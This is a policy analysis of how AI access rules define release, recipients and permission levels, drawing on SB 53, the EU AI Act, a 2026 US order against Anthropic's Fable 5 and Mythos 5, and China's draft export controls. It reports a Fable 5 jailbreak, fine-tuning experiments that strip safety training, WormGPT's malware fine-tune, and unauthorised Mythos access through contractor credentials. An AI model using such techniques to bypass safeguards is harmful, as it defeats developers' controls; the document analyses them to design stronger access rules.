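A drafter can avoid much of this confusion by defining the recipients separately from the act of release. "The public" can mean everyone who gets access without the developer deciding on them individually. The rule should then state whether an automatic check, such as one for age, counts as a decision. "Publication" can mean that the public may download a component and pass it on. "Release" can mean the first time anyone in a given category of outside recipients gets a particular permission over a particular component, so each category has its own release date. Under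 these definitions, a developer that lets only approved security teams query a model has released it to trusted users, but has not released it to the public or published its weights.

### Use inside the developer's company

A company may use a powerful model for months before any outsider sees it. Under SB 53, this isn't deployment, because no third party has access. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must still publish safety frameworks that cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risks of doing so. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

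Under the Commission's guidelines, the AI Act can treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the model supports processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen job applicants in Paris would probably meet the second condition. It is less clear whether a model that writes code for the company's paid chatbot is "essential", since engineers could write the code without it, though more slowly. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model that only helps researchers run experiments would usually fall outside that definition.

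Some duties start before release, however release is defined. A developer that learns during training that its model will pass 10^25 operations has two weeks to notify the Commission.

An access rule should therefore list the developer's own staff as a recipient category. A rule that covers only "release" doesn't require anyone to decide which employees may copy the model's weights or use the model without safeguards.

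### Release in the pending US bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress as of 4 December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

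The meaning of release matters most for the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. If release meant availability to the general public, a developer could supply 20 large customers without approval. If it meant any access by a third party, as "deploy" does in SB 53, the developer might need approval before an outside evaluator could test the model, unless the law made an exception. The regulator might need that evaluator's findings to decide whether to approve the release.

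The definition of deployment can also affect how powers are divided between governments. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a discussion draft from June that would have overridden state laws on how developers build models. The draft covered what developers do before deployment but left states free to regulate how people use AI. Under such a law, a state's power to regulate a model used only inside the company would have depended on whether internal use counted as deployment. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, as Hashim and colleagues note, so this dispute has become less pressing.

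### The order against foreign nationals

The US government already has ways to restrict access without such a law. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

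CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the letter did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for everyone late that evening, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way round the model's safeguards. The government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

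The company complied but objected to the order. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. It also said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Before launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

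The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (Just Security, 2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the June order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

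Access returned in two steps. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of "trusted" US organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

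Lutnick wrote publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). That explained how the controls ended, but the government never said why it had imposed them, as *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) also notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", a complaint that also applies to the trusted-partner list for GPT-5.6.

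If the concern was the jailbreak, nationality was a poor way to choose recipients. An American could use the technique as easily as anyone else. The order also barred foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped fix the weakness. A nationality rule makes more sense if the government fears that a foreign state will obtain the model, but a ban on every foreign national still doesn't distinguish between a Canadian hospital and a Chinese military laboratory.

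### Why the ban reached Americans

To comply with the order and keep its American users, Anthropic would have had to check every user's nationality, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. A developer can see a user's internet address and the country of their payment card, but neither shows citizenship. A location check would admit a French engineer in Boston and block an American in Shanghai.

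Suppose 50 million people in the US use a model and 7 per cent of them are foreign nationals. If the developer blocked only users abroad, it would still admit 3.5 million people whom the order barred. If it checked documents and wrongly passed one foreign national in 1,000, it would admit 3,500. Either outcome would violate a rule that forbids access by "any" foreign national, so a developer that can't identify every foreign national has to exclude everyone to be sure of complying.

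Business accounts make this harder. One contract may cover a company's 5,000 employees, and a firm that builds its own app on the API may have millions of users whom the developer never sees. The developer would have to require each customer to check its own users, and would then have to trust the results. The order affected Anthropic's employees differently, because an employer can ask its own staff for documents.

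A drafter who needs a nationality rule can make it workable by requiring a specified check instead of a perfect result. For example, the rule could accept a passport for individuals and a signed statement for organisations, set a date by which developers must have the checks in place, and protect developers that carry them out properly. It should also cover dual nationals and permanent residents, whom US export rules normally treat like citizens. The first step in restoring Mythos raised a similar question, because a "trusted US organisation" may employ foreign engineers, and approving the organisation doesn't settle whether those engineers can use the model.

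Nationality checks can also conflict with other rules. A developer that blocks people from its download page because of their country of origin risks losing the EU's open-source exemption.

### Place as a recipient category

EU law goes by a user's location rather than nationality, so an American who opens a chatbot in Paris is using it on the EU market. A model can also reach that market through someone else's product. If a US developer supplies a model to a Canadian firm that then sells an app in Germany, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market once the app goes on sale there. The US developer is responsible for the model unless it had clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, in which case the Canadian firm takes on the duties. A developer that wants to rely on this exception should put the exclusion in the contract, because simply not advertising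 in Europe is unlikely to be clear enough.

China's draft export controls are also based on place, but they focus on where the model runs. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

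| Activity | US order of June 2026 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign user abroad queries a restricted model through an API | Barred | Not covered |
| A citizen of the developer's country queries it from abroad | Not barred by nationality | Not covered |
| The developer runs a restricted model on a server abroad | Barred only if foreign nationals have access | Covered |
| Someone abroad downloads weights that are already public | Did not arise, since neither model's weights were public | Exempt |

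"Deploy" therefore has different meanings in China's draft and in SB 53. Under China's draft, a Chinese company that serves a customer in Singapore from a data centre in Beijing doesn't deploy its model abroad, but it would if it moved the service to a server in Singapore. Under SB 53, both arrangements would count as deployment if the model were large enough, because a third party can use it. An international contract that forbids "deploying" a model without permission should state which meaning applies.

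The Chinese approach is much easier to comply with than the June order, because a developer knows where its servers are and doesn't have to check anyone's nationality. But it doesn't prevent distillation, because a foreign laboratory could still query the model through an API. The June order would have barred that laboratory, at least if it used the model openly, but an American could still have emailed the model's answers to a foreign colleague. A rule would have to cover outputs as well as access to prevent that.

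Weights that a developer has published without restrictions generally fall outside US export rules, and China's draft exempts technology that is already public. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can still cut off a dangerous user, may therefore face tighter export controls than one that has published its weights. These exemptions could also encourage developers to publish before new controls take effect.

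China's draft partly addresses this by still requiring a licence, though a simpler one, for open-source exports that aren't already public, so the date of publication matters. If a company posts its weights behind a form the week before the final list appears, officials will have to decide whether those weights count as public and whether "already" means before the draft or before the final list. For now, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

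A company can have its registered office in Delaware, its engineers in Toronto, its servers in Ireland and its owner in Shanghai, so neither nationality nor place fully identifies it. A rule on foreign recipients has to specify which of these facts counts, and it needs a separate test for ownership if ownership counts.

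## Joining recipients to access levels and closing loopholes

Once the access levels and recipient categories are defined, the developer has to decide which category gets which level. It can record these decisions in a grid, with recipients down the side and levels across the top. Each cell holds a decision, a reason and any conditions. Three published frameworks help fill in the grid, although none has much evidence behind it.

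### Three frameworks for filling in the grid

A company filling in the access assessment matrix that Kembery and Reed propose would test what the model can do under each kind of access, for instance whether fine-tuning makes it better at helping with cyberattacks. It would also profile each recipient group's goals, resources, time and skill, since a team of specialists with months to work can get more out of a chat window than a casual user.

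Along with the matrix, a company would promise not to offer any kind of access without a safety case, a structured argument that the access is safe enough. It would also promise to evaluate each kind of access for each group and to keep its decisions under review. More detailed procedures would cover when to extend access ("roll forward") and when to withdraw it ("roll back"), including what counts as a significant test result and who is accountable for the decision. If the evidence is unclear, the company could first let a group use the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored interface. Kembery and Reed urge particular caution about access that a company can't take back.

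Committing in advance is useful because a company that earns money from wide access has a reason to delay withdrawing it. But the proposal comes from a short workshop paper without data. Kembery and Reed give a drafter questions to ask about each cell but don't explain how to answer them.

Hurel and colleagues offer some answers in their access-risk matrix, which rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means that the access helps but isn't the main route, and a low rating means that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are some of the ratings:

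| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Writing to internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High | Not applicable |
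| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The ratings came from the RUSI taskforce's workshops in late 2025. Participants commented on drafts between sessions, and experts reviewed the paper in early 2026. Hurel and colleagues also drew on research and publicly reported incidents. They call the ratings indicative and say some threats are still hypothetical. They don't report how much the experts agreed, so readers can't tell whether a "medium" rating was a consensus or a compromise between "high" and "low".

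At least one entry in the matrix seems wrong. Access that outlasts its term is marked "not applicable" to reading internals, yet a former evaluator whose login still opens the weights is an obvious danger. The ratings also don't depend on who the recipient is, so reading internals is rated "high" for both a careless start-up and a well-secured government institute.

Toh and Jain classify the model itself. Their Tier 1 is for learning and allows anonymous use and open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations may use and whose weights stay unpublished. A system takes the highest tier that any of four criteria indicates:

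T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

The criteria are capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the system's domain (D), and the system's declared use and safety record (S). A tutoring system might score 2 for capability and 1 for both domain and declared use. If it can also act for long periods with authority over outside systems, it scores 3 for autonomy and belongs in Tier 3, and its educational purpose can't lower that tier.

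Taking the highest of the four scores stops a developer from offsetting one dangerous property with several harmless ones. Averaging them would give the tutoring system 1.75. The drawback is that overestimates accumulate across the criteria. If each criterion had an independent 10 per cent chance of being set too high, at least one would be too high for 34 per cent of systems (1 − 0.9^4), though not every such mistake would change the tier. Read literally, Tier 3 would also bar the public from frontier chatbots that hundreds of millions of people already use.

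The evidence for the tiers is uneven. Toh and Jain cite several experiments in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training, which support keeping the most dangerous weights private. But Toh and Jain don't sort any models into tiers, and they describe their curves relating capability to access as illustrative rather than measured. They want independent bodies to assign the tiers, but say the science of evaluation those bodies would rely on is still young.

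The frameworks fit together reasonably well. A drafter can use the tiers to decide how strict the whole grid should be, the RUSI ratings to see which permissions need the most protection, and Kembery and Reed's commitments to set out when each decision would change.

### A grid with nine cells

Suppose a developer hosts a Tier 2 coding model and offers three access levels, which have descriptive names here because publications define AL1 to AL3 differently. The query level gives text answers with all safeguards on. The study level adds log-probabilities, selected activations and fine-tuning, with classifiers off, but everything stays on the developer's servers. The copy level lets the recipient download the weights.

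| | Query | Study | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered public | Yes. The developer can log use and close accounts | No. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and the developer knows little about these users | No. Cannot be reversed |
| University research group | Yes, with a higher query limit for a stated project | Case by case, and only the permissions the project needs | No. The group can do its experiments on the developer's servers. Cannot be reversed |
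| Independent evaluator | Yes, including before release | Yes, for the length of the evaluation, because a release decision may depend on it | Only if an essential test can't run on the developer's servers, and with senior approval. Cannot be reversed |

A developer could justify some different entries in the grid. For example, Toh and Jain would allow controlled downloads of some Tier 2 models, so a university might get a copy of a weaker one. The grid also depends on the developer having already checked what recipients could learn by pooling their permissions.

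Access at the query and study levels is only partly reversible. The developer can close an account, but it can't retrieve answers that the user has saved. At the copy level, the developer loses control completely, because the recipient no longer needs the developer's servers.

A model shared at the copy level can leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared publicly on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues, citing a letter from two US senators to Meta, treat this as accidental exposure caused by human and technical errors and poor protection. "Accidental" describes Meta's part in the leak, but someone had to put the files on BitTorrent.

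Even if Meta's vetting was right about nearly every applicant, one public copy of the weights made the distinction between approved researchers and everyone else meaningless. Before letting any recipient download weights, a developer should therefore ask whether it could accept the public having them too. If it couldn't, the recipient needs a very strong reason to download them instead of working on the developer's servers.

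Every "yes" or "case by case" also needs terms for extending and withdrawing access. For the university group at the study level, the developer might start with three months of access to selected activations and add fine-tuning if the group has kept to its plan. It could commit to suspending an account within a day if someone uses it from an unregistered address, and to ending fine-tuning if new tests show that fine-tuned versions give much more help with cyberattacks. If it withdraws access for a reason unrelated to safety, such as cost, 60 days' notice would let students finish their experiments. These terms are invented, but they are specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer kept them.

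### Searching the rows for false recipients

The drafter should next read the grid from the point of view of someone who wants access they shouldn't have. The easiest way to get it is to claim to belong to a recipient category with more access. If applicants only have to tick a box to say they are researchers, a member of the public can get researcher access by ticking it.

One remedy is to treat applicants' statements the way Toh and Jain treat a developer's declared purpose, which can raise a system's tier but can't lower it below what the system's capability demands. An applicant's statement can be enough to narrow their access, for instance to one project, but any statement that widens it needs evidence from someone else. This shuts out applicants whose work nobody else can confirm, so the developer should accept several kinds of evidence.

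A company can also apply through a subsidiary. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, such as China, were still using them through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report of a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore used to get round controls.

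On 4 September 2025 Anthropic responded by banning organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported jurisdiction, wherever they operate. The ban includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. A firm registered in Singapore with engineers in London is therefore barred if a Beijing company owns 60 per cent of it.

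The US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule uses a similar test for exports, extending the restrictions on certain listed parties to foreign companies they own. The government has suspended the rule until January 2027, but its wording settles several points that Anthropic's announcement leaves open, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. For Anthropic, "restricted" in the table means headquartered in an unsupported region. For the Affiliates Rule, it means on one of the relevant US lists. The applicants are all outside the US because the Affiliates Rule excludes US companies.

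| Who owns the applicant | Anthropic: more than 50% | Affiliates Rule: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| One restricted company owns exactly 50% | Not met | Met |
| Two restricted companies own 30% and 25% | Probably met, but the announcement doesn't expressly say to add the shares | Met |
| A restricted company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the applicant | Unclear, since 60% of 60% is only 36% | Met |
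| A restricted company owns 40% and appoints most of the board | Not met, though the wider control test may apply | Not automatically met |

The last row shows why an ownership percentage isn't enough. Anthropic's announcement mentions control as well as ownership. Including control covers more cases but is harder to apply, because board appointments and management rights are often set out in private contracts. The Affiliates Rule counts only ownership, so it is more predictable but easier to evade.

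Anthropic's announcement also doesn't say how the company will find out who owns a customer. The US rule puts that burden on the exporter. According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*, an exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a company, but not how much, has to find out or apply for a licence. If several listed parties together own at least half of a company, it is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of them, even if the owner under those terms has a smaller stake than the others. An AI developer could copy both provisions, but it would then turn away some honest firms whose investors won't disclose their stakes.

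An ownership test doesn't stop applicants who lie about who they are. The Decoder named Alibaba among the companies that Anthropic's rule could affect. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of distilling Claude on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, the rule clearly prohibited Alibaba's use but didn't prevent it.

### Contractors and vendors

A grid can leave out people who already have access. Developers use outside firms to test models, prepare data and run computer systems, and these firms' staff may use a model without applying as recipients.

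Something like this reportedly happened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had opened to about 40 organisations. Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day the model was announced. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor, and that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that they also guessed the model's location, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

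Anthropic has confirmed less than this. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* quotes the company as saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. At that point, Anthropic had found no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. The details of how the group got in come from Bloomberg's source and the material Bloomberg saw.

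These accounts contain no sign that anyone copied the weights, so shutting off the group's access would have ended its use of the model. Ending use this way was no longer possible with LLaMA.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access, and that a leak was "bound to happen". As an illustration, if 4,000 people each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98 per cent. A grid that lists "40 organisations" badly understates how many people the developer is trusting.

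Vendors should have their own row in the grid, with their own permissions and end dates. The developer should name the vendor's approved staff and give each a separate login, and it shouldn't rely on a model's address staying secret. Hurel and colleagues also recommend assessing an evaluator's security before granting access and requiring it to report breaches. These conditions will exclude some small vendors that can't afford the security work, and projects will have to wait whenever a vendor adds staff.

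### Access through another company's platform

A developer's rule binds the companies it deals with, but those companies have their own customers. If a cloud platform or app offers the model to anyone with a credit card, a person who fails the developer's checks can get access there instead.

Some sellers do this without permission. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial "shadow" market that offers discounted access to frontier models without geographical restrictions. It attributes the market's growth partly to researchers in places where developers don't offer access, and to prices that individuals and students can't afford. Some sellers make deceptive claims about what they supply, so buyers may not get the model they paid for. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that resell its API from unsupported countries, but suspending a seller does little to identify the buyers.

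A company may also pass on access without realising it. After the US order against foreign nationals in June 2026, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that called the suspended models through an API. A company that had told its foreign employees to stop using Claude could still have given them access through one of these tools.

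Attackers can also get in through trusted software. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. These tokens let one program use another without a password, and the attackers used them to take large volumes of customer data. The case, which Hurel and colleagues cite, didn't involve a restricted model, but attackers could use a stolen token for a model's API in the same way.

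To close the platform gap, the rule should treat the end user, whether a person or an organisation, as the recipient. A platform could offer restricted levels only if it applies the developer's definitions, identifies each user to the developer, and can cut off one user without closing the whole service. Small app makers may be unable to meet these conditions, and would then lose access to the restricted levels. Ordinary public access can stay simpler because the grid already allows it for anyone who registers.

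### Shared accounts and people who move

Approving an organisation doesn't determine which of its people may use the model. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* describes one way to limit access within an organisation. After Anthropic grants a programme to the organisation, an administrator has to attach it to a particular workspace and add the approved users. Some programmes can't run in the organisation's default workspace.

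This is much better than switching on access for a whole company, but it depends on the administrator adding the right people. A seat limit also counts members, so three colleagues sharing one login take up one seat. Individual logins with a physical security key make sharing less convenient, and unusual patterns of use, such as one login active in two cities at once, can reveal some of the sharing that still happens.

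Academic programmes are often vague about who is responsible for a team. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give researchers access to frontier AI or the computing to run it, using their public documents as of 19 September. In both of two separate AI-assisted readings of the documents, nine programmes stated who was eligible. Five programmes in one reading and seven in the other didn't state who was liable for use and for people added later. The readings often differed on individual programmes on this point, so the range is only a rough guide. It still suggests that the people who write these rules take more care over who may apply than over what happens when a successful applicant adds students.

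Approved people also change jobs. A university researcher with study-level access, Dr Lee, might join a rival developer. If the approval names only Dr Lee, the access can move to the new employer, and if it names only the Lee laboratory, the old login may keep working after Dr Lee has gone. The approval should cover a named person in a named post and end when the person leaves or the post changes. Hurel and colleagues recommend offboarding procedures and checks for dormant accounts.

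Closing a departing user's login doesn't recover what they have already taken. In 2025, for example, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputing centres. An access rule should also require departing users to return or delete stored outputs, though the developer can't fully verify compliance. Strictly ending access on departure most affects researchers on short contracts, who may have to reapply every year or two to continue the same work.

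### Modified copies

A grid that grants or refuses "the model" may not cover a changed version. If the university group fine-tunes the coding model and the result appears on the developer's system under a new name, a visiting student without approval could argue that the restrictions apply only to the original.

A modified model may be more dangerous than the original. Toh and Jain point out that a safety evaluation applies to the exact model tested. They cite an experiment that undid safety training with about 100 examples, and another in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened it. In a third, researchers removed safety training from GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers therefore doesn't prevent such changes, but it does let the developer detect them and withdraw the modified model.

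WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023, shows how a model that anyone can modify can be misused. Its creator started with the open model GPT-J 6B and claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware, and GPT-J's developers had no way to switch WormGPT off.

The rule should therefore extend to any model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original. The developer can let the group that made a modified version use it, and retest it before anyone else uses it. If the rule also covers models trained on the original's outputs, it formally closes the distillation gap, but it may forbid a researcher from training even a tiny classifier on a few hundred answers. The drafter can avoid this by exempting small models that can't generate text.

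### Access that never expires

Old permissions are easy to forget because nobody has to do anything to keep them. Both readings in Lavinda found that six of the ten programmes stated no duration, although the readings differed on liability. Ten programmes are too few to represent the whole field, and a programme whose public terms give no end date may still set one in a private agreement.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of access outlasting its term as high for people who can change a model's internals or reach its computing infrastructure. Their example is weak because it concerns a contractor to Anthropic that left a folder of guidance open to anyone online, which is a missing restriction rather than access that continued after it should have ended. They report no evidence that anyone misused the folder's contents.

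Ordinary security practice is reason enough to set end dates for access. A login that expires automatically protects the developer even if nobody reports that a project has finished. Long studies could stop halfway if a renewal is late, but a reminder two months before the end date, and an extension while the developer considers a renewal, would prevent most of these interruptions.

### Redrafting one clause

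These repairs are easier to judge in a single clause. Suppose a developer's policy says:

> Trusted researchers may access the model for safety research.

Nobody can tell from this who is trusted, what they may do or for how long. The first redraft replaces the loose terms:

> A person employed by or enrolled at a research organisation, as defined in Annex A, may use the study level in Annex B for a safety project that the developer has approved in writing.

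This wording closes the self-declaration loophole by requiring applicants to show a link to a qualifying organisation. It also stops anyone from reading "access" as permission to download the weights. It now excludes unaffiliated researchers and people who want to explore the model without a defined project. The words "or enrolled at" are needed to include doctoral students, who in many countries have no employment contract.

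The second redraft adds these sentences:

> No competing developer or restricted company may control the organisation. Competing developers and restricted companies may not together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or through other companies. Only people named in the approval, including contractors, may use the access, each through their own account. They may not give anyone else access or unpublished outputs.

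A rival can no longer apply through a subsidiary, and the control test covers an owner with a 40 per cent stake and most of the board seats. An approved group can't share a login or resell its access, though no wording can stop a named user from reading an answer aloud to someone else. The addition also excludes an institute that a rival half-owns, even if its research is excellent. An assistant who joins during the project has no access until the developer adds their name. A co-author at another university would also need approval to check the raw outputs, so the developer needs a quick way to add people.

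The third redraft deals with time and copies:

> Access ends on the date in the approval, which may be no more than 12 months after access starts, or when the named person leaves the organisation, whichever is earlier. These terms also cover any model made by modifying this one. No one may remove the weights of either model from the developer's servers.

Old logins now expire, a researcher can't take access to a new employer, and a fine-tuned version remains under the same rules as the original. The last sentence prevents a repeat of the LLaMA release if the developer's servers block downloads. The new limits exclude researchers who need to work offline or want to publish modified weights so that others can repeat their experiments. A three-year study now needs at least two renewals. If the people, project and permissions haven't changed, a renewal should need only a short confirmation.

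## Checking for unfair exclusion

Each redraft of the clause on trusted researchers closed a loophole but also shut out some honest applicants. Some of those refusals are fair, but an access rule excludes people unfairly when it treats applicants differently even though they pose the same risk and have the same need.

Suppose two researchers want to study how a model answers questions about medicines. Both have published similar work, and both would use the developer's servers. If the developer accepts only the one with a university post, it is unfair to the other. Refusing the second researcher would be justified if they wanted to download the weights to an unprotected laptop, because the risk would be higher.

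Applicants can also differ in need. When Anthropic enlarged Project Glasswing, its early programme for the Mythos models, it picked organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If places are limited, a hospital with 200,000 patients can fairly wait longer than a national power company. It would be unfair to admit one hospital before a similar one because its director knows someone at Anthropic.

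A drafter can test a rule by inventing an applicant and changing one fact, such as the employer or country, while keeping risk and need the same. If the decision changes, the rule is probably unfair.

### Common causes

Affiliation is a tempting stand-in for trust because it is easy to check. Requiring identity documents can also exclude people unfairly. OpenAI's identity check for individual members of its cyber programme requires a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A refugee with an expired passport could fail this check despite being no more dangerous than someone who passes.

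Price can exclude people whom the rule admits. CNA's *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* gives the price of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7. A security scan that used 2 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens would cost $75,000 with Mythos and $15,000 with Opus. A small bank might skip the scan because of the $60,000 difference, which a large bank would hardly notice.

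Both the application and the terms of access can exclude people by language. An English-only form puts some applicants at a disadvantage before anyone looks at their work. Kembery and colleagues add that a ban on fine-tuning could most affect people who need to improve a model in a language it handles badly.

An applicant's country can indicate real risk, for example if the government there could force a company to hand over its access. But refusing everyone from that country, including people who have moved abroad and work for a trusted employer, ignores large differences in risk.

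A developer may also choose who gets to criticize it. If it reads research plans before granting access, it can see which studies might embarrass it. It can then block them without openly refusing, by repeatedly asking for details or never replying.

### Researcher access in 2024

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Harrington and Vermeulen studied the companies' policies and interviewed outside researchers, mostly in March and April 2024. The companies' access programmes have changed since then, but the weaknesses the report found are still useful to check for.

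The developers decided who got access and which research deserved it. OpenAI took four to six weeks to process applications for free API credits and didn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, so they couldn't tell whether their plan was weak or their form incomplete. Harrington and Vermeulen also cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. This impression doesn't prove favouritism, but it is hard to dispel when rejected applicants are given no reasons.

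Cost was another barrier. Anthropic offered researchers $1,000 in credits but didn't exempt them from its usage policy. Safety tests often try to make a model break its rules, which looks the same as misuse to the developer. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without refunds after researchers tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material. OpenAI let suspended users appeal, but few of the companies had an adequate appeals process.

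Some of the exclusion came from developers' choices about whom to invite. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts who tested GPT-4 before release were disproportionately English-speaking academics from the US, Canada and the UK. Such a group could easily miss failures that appear only in Swahili. OpenAI later recruited testers through an open call that aimed for more geographic variety, but published nothing about whom it selected.

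Harrington and Vermeulen also warn that the EU definition of a research organisation may exclude researchers at groups that combine research with advocacy, which is common in work on AI's social effects. Their report uses policies and researchers' concerns to show that developers were able to choose their critics. It doesn't show how often they did so, because it doesn't include refusal rates.

### Who was left out in 2026

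The evidence on Project Glasswing is better because security flaws are publicly recorded. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares flaws disclosed by the programme's large US partners with those disclosed by Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The programme also left out independent researchers who earn a bounty for each valid report of a flaw in a company's software.

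The partners more than doubled their disclosures relative to the excluded firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the partners' flaws within a month. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Giving the makers of widely used software early access therefore seems to have made that software safer, which supports Anthropic's choice of partners.

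Researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch. They reported about two and a half times as many in other companies' code and were just as likely to stay active. These counts don't show whether the researchers earned as much as before. The study also can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had given them access, since none of them had it.

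How much these researchers lost depends on what else they could use. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. But reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new flaw, and Mythos Preview outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 57.2 to 40.7 in a US government test of writing working attacks, which Mosk cites.

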